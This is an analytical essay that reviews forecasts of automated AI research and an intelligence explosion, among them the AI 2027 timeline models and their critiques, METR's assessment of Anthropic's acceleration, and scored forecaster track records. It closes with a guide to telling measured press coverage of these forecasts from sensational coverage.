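The timeline model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods started from METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, estimated at 15 minutes in early 2025, and extended the trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought that was ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought it was 1.5 months. Both gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

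titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the second curve. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out that it reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on how good AI is at the start. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that date is 45 months away. The table gives the time needed to reach Jurkovic's threshold, taken here as 250 working hours, before any allowance for AI speeding up the research.

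| Starting time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 17 years | 3.7 years |

On the super-exponential curve, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays arrival by only 15 months. The assumption that each doubling is 10% quicker than the last matters far more. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite in 90 months instead of 45, and at 15% it would take 30. The first version of the model nevertheless used exactly 10% in every simulation, with little explanation.

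A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal acknowledged, but someone has to show that it fits those years. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

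Some of the other problems were easier to fix:

- **Speed-ups counted backwards.** The model also assumed that AI was already accelerating research. When titotal ran that part of it back to 2022, it implied that progress had since become more than 60% faster, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help was 3% to 30%.
- **A graph from outside the model.** The authors had shared a striking curve of time horizons that their code did not produce. Its caption gave 15% quicker doublings, and Lifland later agreed that it did not represent the model.
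- **An unused calculation.** The second method appeared to fit a curve to scores on a test of machine learning research. The simulations actually used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding those dates in a table.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed to several changes, and an updated model let the 10% vary. The forecasters defended publishing a flawed model, saying it showed their reasoning and let others criticise and improve it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but said the demand for a close match with past data sometimes went too far. *The practical value of flawed models* also defended imperfect models, although its author had already set the probability of the super-exponential curve to about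 zero when experimenting with the code.

titotal was right about the curve. A forecast that barely changes when the starting ability falls 60-billion-fold takes almost nothing from the data on current AI. But a bad argument for a date doesn't make the date wrong. Lifland had distrusted his own model enough to put his personal median at 2030, when the model gave December 2028.

### Four revisions in a year

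In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later, largely because the team assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR offered a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. In Kwa's model, the automated share of AI research rises gradually, with no separate milestone for full automation of coding, and the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa worried that one input to the larger model, which sets how much easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the date for automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Readers can see much more easily which assumption the date depends on in a shorter model, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

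By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

In the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added a forecast based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 would rise from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, so an automated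 coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The starting value is hard to measure. Starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would shorten the wait to 13 months. METR's trial data gave speed-up factors of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection had lowered those figures. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons independently gave nearly the same date. The methods use different data, but he chose the main inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be more convincing if three people had each set one method's inputs without seeing the others' results.

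The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly a system that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

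| Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3–5 years later than in the old model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think 2027 likely |

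The rows describe different events. An automated coder is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar than both. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. A reader who compares only the years would therefore misjudge how much the authors have changed their minds.

The November forecast also depends heavily on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If Anthropic sped up mainly because it was catching up with OpenAI, there is much less reason for the revision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, broadly agrees with the move towards earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating it as the baseline. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose slow-takeoff view was once between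 Hanson's and Yudkowsky's, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

If a scenario includes numbers, anyone can measure how fast actual progress is relative to the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%.

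The authors graded their own work, and the grade depends on the method. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. For the August figure, they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They deserve credit for publishing these choices, but a grader with no stake in the result would be better.

Individual milestones are more informative than the average. The revenue figures in the table come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and the other figures come from the authors.

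| Milestone | AI 2027 | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion a year | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on the Epoch index |
| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects | By mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against major criminal groups and insiders | By mid-2026 | Not achieved |
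| AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast | About March 2027 | About October 2026, on METR's estimate |

The scenario underestimated revenue growth and, if METR is right, the acceleration itself. It predicted changes in politics and security too early. The authors consider their forecast of public attention to AI their largest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change, but they suspect the survey was a poor choice.

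In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. The length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 had projected, and the gap was widening. Real work is messier than METR's test tasks, so this is a serious objection to forecasts of economic or research ability based directly on test results. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, because AI can speed research up by doing many short tasks. Naam also had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration.

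### The track record of AI forecasts

For decades, forecasters mostly predicted human-level AI too early. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of it in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. A date that close can interest an audience, but few people will remember to check it when it arrives. If the interval stays the same whatever the year, the evidence available that year probably has little influence on the predicted date.

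Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and many people repeated the finding. In 2016 AI Impacts discovered that it came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that seemed to separate experts from non-experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, which allowed AI Impacts to find the mistake, and they accepted the correction. In AI Impacts' own comparison, researchers working on human-level AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, either because they knew more or because optimists choose that work.

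Recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

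| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
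| An unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

The last forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He traces his errors mainly to the faster trend that began in 2024. He couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated gains from low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

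Nearly all of these misses would follow from one mistaken belief, that the 2024 trend would fade, so they are closer to one large error than to five independent ones. Most of the questions also concern tests that developers try to beat. On wider effects, most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

The recent record does not invalidate the older one. Armstrong and Sotala studied predicted dates for human-level AI, often decades away, while most of Todd's questions concern test scores and revenue a year or two ahead. Forecasters who underestimated progress on FrontierMath could still predict an intelligence explosion too early.

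### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms or non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI would automate AI research, what milestones to watch for, whether companies would release such systems, and what risks and remedies the researchers saw.

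Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

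People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. One company researcher expected time horizons to double every four months and wanted to know when they would reach 40 hours, which he thought was perhaps five doublings away. At that rate they would reach it in about spring 2027, so METR's data could soon contradict his prediction. A doctoral student thought language models could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. That difficulty also makes the student's view much harder to test.

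The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. If half of those invited had considered the risk urgent, and had been four times as likely as the rest to accept, the sample would still have contained 20 people who were worried and 5 who were not. Seven participants came from searches for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten came through personal networks and recommendations. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people who disagreed with each other, and they do not claim to have found a consensus. Their study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find convincing than of how many hold each view.

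The paper also leaves room for doubt by giving two definitions of "intelligence explosion". One mentions exponential growth, which AI has arguably had for years, and the other mentions explosive growth beyond human comprehension. A researcher could easily accept the first and reject the second. One author developed the categories alone, the AI model Claude sorted the answers for the charts, and no second person checked whether the categories were applied consistently.

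### Interests, selection and two kinds of expertise

Company researchers have seen unreleased systems and watched earlier objections fail. They also have salaries, shares and investors that depend on continued progress, and several interviewees noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Academics also face pressures. One said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said that academic culture rewards criticism. The two groups could therefore disagree because of knowledge, money, reputation or recruitment, and 25 interviews can't separate these causes.

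Marcus thinks scenarios like AI 2027 are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if they help the companies raise money, that is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is right. By Todd's scoring, the people with the largest financial stake were more accurate than the superforecasters, who had almost no stake.

Skill at forecasting is also different from knowledge of AI. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Their record comes mostly from questions on subjects such as elections and conflicts, where the past is usually a good guide. Caution about a recent change of trend normally helps them, but it made them slow to adjust their forecasts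 about AI.

Technical expertise did not prevent the same error. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a solution to a great mathematical problem knew how AI systems worked, but building systems gives people little practice at putting probabilities on dates. Even specialists in AI progress were surprised in 2026. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The sensible course is to ask engineers what currently stops AI from doing a task, ask forecasters how often such obstacles have been overcome on schedule, and check both answers against people's scored predictions.

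### What a dated forecast should include

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human help, and 30% for 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the subject, but his argument uses public evidence, such as Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. They achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. Clark thinks AI can already automate much or all of the engineering, but is less sure about research that needs new ideas.

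The forecast gives probabilities for an event at two dates, so it also implies a conditional probability. If the 30% covers everything up to the end of 2027 and nothing has happened by then, the forecaster's figures imply a 43% chance for 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 points). If he gives a very different number at that point, readers can ask what changed his estimate.

Clark also states what a miss would mean, which few forecasters do. If automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency. That seems too strong, since he gives a miss a 40% chance and a one-year delay could have a much more ordinary cause, such as a shortage of chips. The event also needs a more precise definition, because he first describes a system that could "plausibly" build its successor and later one that is able to do so. A company might own such a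 system for a year without risking an expensive training run on it.

Forecasts often describe the predicted event too vaguely to be checked. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out a precise meaning before anyone could test the prediction. Redwood thought it unlikely to come true but gave Anthropic some credit for making it, and wished the company had also predicted what would happen on the way. Such intermediate predictions can show that a forecast is failing while there is still time to change plans. Marcus's statement that human-level AI is not coming in 2027 has a date but no probability, so readers can't tell how much it would count against him if it came.

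Conditions can make a forecast hard to prove wrong. The AI Futures Project's current dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. This condition usefully separates a technical question from a political one, but the forecasters could blame almost any miss on a new regulation or a brief pause. They should say in advance how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast, just as users of Chalmers's argument need to decide beforehand what counts as a defeater. They could also give a second, unconditional probability, which most people making plans need.

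Forecasters should keep their old forecasts public and explain whether each revision comes from new evidence, a corrected model or a changed question. Some revision is expected, and a forecaster who never moved a date would be ignoring the evidence. Repeated moves in the same direction are a problem, because the forecaster could have anticipated the next one and made it already. The AI Futures Project's dates don't show this pattern, since they moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but swings of several years suggest that any single version should be read with a wide margin of error. Readers can correct for a consistent pattern themselves. Todd calculates that anyone who read company leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well.

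## Telling measured accounts from sensational ones

Most people learn about forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and the evidence for them, from news stories, newsletters and posts. A measured account links each claim to evidence that readers can check, and claims no more than that evidence supports. A sensational account makes a claim seem better supported than it is, through its wording, choice of numbers or omissions. Accounts of either kind can reach alarming or reassuring conclusions, and can appear in journals or on blogs.

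Two reports on METR's time horizons treat very similar results in opposite ways. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave the 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, added that it fell to 27 minutes at 80% reliability, and reported METR's view that the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise. The newsletter Natural 20 wrote that the same model could "reliably" complete tasks of more than five hours, although a 50% horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. For the next model, Opus 4.6, the newsletter gave 14.5 hours and presented the top of the confidence interval, 98 hours, as even more impressive. But METR considers its measurements above about 16 hours unreliable, because so few of its tasks are that long. The upper limit of 98 hours therefore mainly means that METR could not rule it out, and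 a worse test would have produced an even higher limit.

Sceptics sensationalise too. Gary Marcus announced in a headline that the AI 2027 scenario had "officially been postponed", treating a revised forecast as final. The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again. Even a good correction can have an overstated title. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* is an example, because not everyone had misread METR's first time-horizon study. The article objected, with good reason, that many people had taken the study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. The study had little to do with that question and, if anything, was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

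### How "could" becomes "will"

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude from preliminary evidence that AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They don't estimate how likely this is. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

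They also grade the evidence on each obstacle. Limited data suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The evidence on computing power is mixed, the effect of data shortages varies between fields, and the evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is indirect. They have no direct evidence on slow steps such as training runs.

One quotable figure is that a year's progress at today's pace might take about five weeks. It comes from averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast. The 17 months begin only once AI does all the research. The calculation also assumes that returns stay at the same level and that no other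 bottleneck appears.

In the Axios story *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) writes that, according to the paper, AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. Later, under "Reality check", Olson explains that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain and lists the main obstacles. The whole story is fair, but someone who read only the first few paragraphs would think the researchers had predicted an explosion.

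Chan and colleagues wrote that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, but the headline Axios supplied for link previews also changed this condition to "if AI begins improving itself". That has already happened if self-improvement is defined broadly.

Olson repeats the estimate that one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers, but omits Chan and colleagues' assumption that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Chan and colleagues divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses on a day's research work. This gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. If expert-level AI cost a hundred times as much to run, the central estimate would fall to 200,000.

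None of these changes was necessary to make the story exciting. Stan's article *The window for action may close* (2026) has a headline at least as dramatic, but it keeps "could" and describes the paper's extrapolation to mid-2028 as tentative.

Writers can also mistake an infinity in a model for a real event. Extending the calculation behind the five-week figure makes software efficiency infinite about 19 months after full automation, and a careless writer could report that as the date of the singularity. Chan and colleagues call infinite progress in finite time impossible, and they stop their calculation at a tenfold speed-up. A sceptic would be wrong to argue that the tenfold speed-up is impossible because infinite progress is.

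The five-week figure is much less secure than it sounds. In the main text, Chan and colleagues give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and say that the uncertainty is substantial. The 90% ranges are in an endnote, and in two of the three fields they extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, values at which progress would slow down. Even a value slightly above 1 changes the result completely. With the same β and an r of 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, a tenfold speed-up would take about seven years and 47 doublings of efficiency. That is a factor of about 140 trillion, which is more than the ten trillion that Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated as the limit for better software. (Davidson is also an author of this paper.)

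### Reporting METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment gave journalists two very different numbers: its own estimate that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and the staff's guess that they were about 12 times as productive. If progress itself were 12 times as fast, a year's worth at the earlier pace would take one month, whereas at METR's estimate it would take more than six. Journalists also had to decide what to say about Anthropic's redactions.

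A short Infobae news story gave both of METR's ranges and described the redactions. It also explained that METR considered the 12-fold answers very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and one person's gain differs from a whole company's. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, which takes about two minutes to read, Lorica (2026) reported that the estimate varies widely with the method of analysis and falls when it includes other companies' models, but still considered the main finding significant.

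KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opens with "around twice as quickly" without a range, but it says the estimate concerns well-specified tasks and describes the redactions. The headline of EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also omits a range, but the line beneath it mentions substantial uncertainty and the lack of decisive evidence that AI caused the gain.

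None of these reports leads with the 12-fold figure. The Indian Express gives METR's interval and discusses the redactions in detail, but it lists that figure among its key takeaways without METR's warning. It calls the figure self-reported, but that helps only readers who already know how unreliable such answers are. When METR (2026) wrote about its own survey of AI use in May, it said the method's most severe problem was that people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately. That survey had separate questions about speed and the value of the work. The many small jobs that people give to agents can raise speed much more than value.

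Sorting accounts by outlet would not have worked well here. The German-language site uncutnews.ch reprinted METR's own summary, including its ranges and caveats, below a preface by Patrick Wood, who keeps a personal "multiplier" for AI ability. Wood pointed out that METR used the word "acceleration" 153 times, found its reasoning sound, and shortened his multiplier's doubling time from 3.1 months to 3.0. But METR was investigating whether there had been an acceleration, so it would have used the word often even if it had found none.

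The most alarming of these accounts is thezvi's post, which is also one of the easiest to check. thezvi thinks that self-improvement at this pace would probably kill everyone, but quotes enough of METR's report for readers to compare that conclusion with the evidence. The post's opening summary is less precise than the quotations. It says "There are no clear bottlenecks in the way", whereas METR had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months and was not confident in that assessment. Failing to find a bottleneck in 11 weeks is some evidence that none exists, but it is far from proof. The post also calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR had said only that such values would not surprise it.

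### Sixty years without an explosion

Sceptics can rely just as heavily on missing evidence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years of research have produced "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. Nobody has publicly reported a case since, under a strict definition that requires sustained self-improvement without human help. METR found that even at Anthropic, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

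But Good's argument concerns what happens after a machine outdoes people at designing machines, and no such machine existed in those sixty years. Believers and sceptics would both have expected no explosion. El Louadi claims that the long absence demands a "Bayesian update toward skepticism", and it does, but the update is tiny. If believers would have given a 98% chance of seeing no explosion by 2025, and sceptics 100%, a reader who began with a 20% belief in the hypothesis should lower it to 19.7%.

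Several of El Louadi's other claims contain the words "no", "every" or "ever", which makes them easy to test. He writes that every experiment designed to test self-improvement has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. His examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason for longer before they answer but do not redesign themselves. In the Anthropic test that Clark cites, the speed-up that AI models achieved did not level off but grew roughly 18-fold in less than a year, although this was not an autonomous loop because people directed the models' development.

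El Louadi also claims that no leading model has ever proposed, tested or introduced a new kind of architecture that its creators had not supplied. This claim has held up better. Jaffe and Sherburn later found nothing in the AI submissions they examined that was new to the literature. But AI companies keep much of their research secret, so outsiders can't know that no model has ever done this.

El Louadi's classification of recursive self-improvement as "unobserved" also depends partly on his definition, which requires a process without people. He cites the report on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, to support this classification. Chan and colleagues cite the same report in connection with advances in training efficiency. Both uses are defensible, because the broader meaning of the term allows human involvement.

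His main graph can't support the claim that progress has had no inflection point. He calculated the line labelled as observed from the growth of training compute, using a power law published in 2020 to predict loss, rather than plotting test results. If computing power grows by a fixed percentage each year, and loss falls as a power of computing power, the logarithm of loss has to fall in a straight line. The graph would therefore have shown no inflection point even if AI had taken over all research halfway along it. Epoch AI used actual test scores and found the speed-up of April 2024, well within the period that the graph covers, though AI itself probably didn't cause it.

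The same graph has dashed lines for the fast takeoff that Good and Bostrom supposedly predicted for these years. Good gave no growth rate, and Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations. El Louadi thus treats illustrative curves as dated predictions and then counts their failure against the theory.

A second graph shows rising research spending alongside shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so once the best model has passed 84%, a gain of 16 points is impossible however well research is going. The spending figures are also doubtful, because they come largely from firms that track investment deals, and the last figure is a projection.

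El Louadi makes his opponents sound more certain than they are. He writes that AI 2027 and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assert that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the prediction in the book's title is conditional, and Kokotajlo's median date was already later than the one in his AI 2027 scenario. Although El Louadi is a critic, he makes the same change from "could" to "will" that appeared in coverage of Chan and colleagues.

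Much of the remaining argument concerns motives. Following the technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, El Louadi argues that talk of superintelligence mainly distracts people from the power of a few companies. This could be true even if an explosion is coming. A motive is a good reason to check a forecast for errors, but only an error counts against the forecast. People with an obvious interest sometimes point out weaknesses in their own figures. In its June essay on self-improvement, Anthropic warned that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

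Near the end, El Louadi correctly concedes that data up to 2025 do not rule out future acceleration, but earlier he described his two graphs as "fundamentally refuting the core mechanism". The concession fits his evidence much better, and within a year METR reported signs of such an acceleration.

### Ten questions to put to any text

Good work often does badly on one or two of these questions, but a reader who finds several bad answers should check the original source before repeating the claim.

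| Question | Chan and colleagues | Coverage of METR's assessment | El Louadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the writers define the event? | Yes, but they set no exact rate | Mostly: faster gains on well-specified tasks | Yes: sustained self-improvement without people |
| Do they keep "could" separate from "will"? | Mostly | Mostly, since METR measured past progress | No, when describing opponents |
| Does the measure suit the claim? | Partly: efficiency stands in for research ability | Partly: the tasks are easy to check | No: predicted loss, and an exam with little room left for gains |
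| Do striking numbers have ranges? | Only in an endnote | Yes in Infobae, Lorica and The Indian Express; not in KSL's opening | No |
| Can readers check the evidence? | Yes | Only partly, because of the redactions | Partly: one key quotation has no reference |
| Do they include the best contrary evidence? | Much of it, but not the lower estimates of r | Infobae and uncutnews.ch include METR's own doubts | Hardly any |
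| What do they make of a model's infinity? | They call it impossible | It does not arise | He treats illustrative curves as predictions |
| Do they treat missing evidence as proof? | No, they ask for more data | thezvi's opening comes close | Yes |
| Do they offer motives as arguments? | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| Do they say what would change their minds? | They list useful data but no thresholds | Rarely | He asks for replicable evidence but sets no threshold |

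### Academic failings and the uses of vivid writing

References and a cautious tone do not guarantee a sound argument. El Louadi's paper has tables, figures and citations, but it supports its claim that people control every stage of AI development with a quotation from "McKenzie et al. (2025)", a work missing from its reference list. Readers therefore can't check one of the paper's most important sentences.

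Chan and colleagues are far more careful, but their paper has faults too. They write in the abstract that AI is "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years, while the forecast in the main text rests partly on extrapolations they call tentative. They acknowledge in an endnote that r is lower when only labour grows, and in the supplement that past growth in computing power may have inflated the existing estimates, but they don't give the size of the correction. Ho and Whitfill, whose figures they use, calculated it, and all of their central estimates fell below 1.

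They also ask readers to imagine a tenth as many researchers as today, which would probably slow AI progress dramatically. This is persuasive, but it is little evidence of what ten times as many would do. If labour and computing power start out equally important and σ is 0.5, having a tenth as many researchers would reduce research effort by 82%, to less than a fifth of its former level, while having ten times as many would raise it by 82%, which is less than double.

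Vivid writing can help readers understand a claim and test it. "A year's progress in five weeks" is much easier to grasp than a growth exponent of 1.39, and it is just as accurate if the conditions are stated with it. The dates and revenue figures in AI 2027 made the story gripping and let readers measure how far it was from what happened.

Even a mocking phrase can be specific enough to check. El Louadi borrows the term "digital lettuce" from the economist David McWilliams, who applied it to AI chips because he expects them to lose their value quickly. The rising rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, suggests that AI chips have held their value fairly well so far, at least while demand for computing power grows faster than supply.
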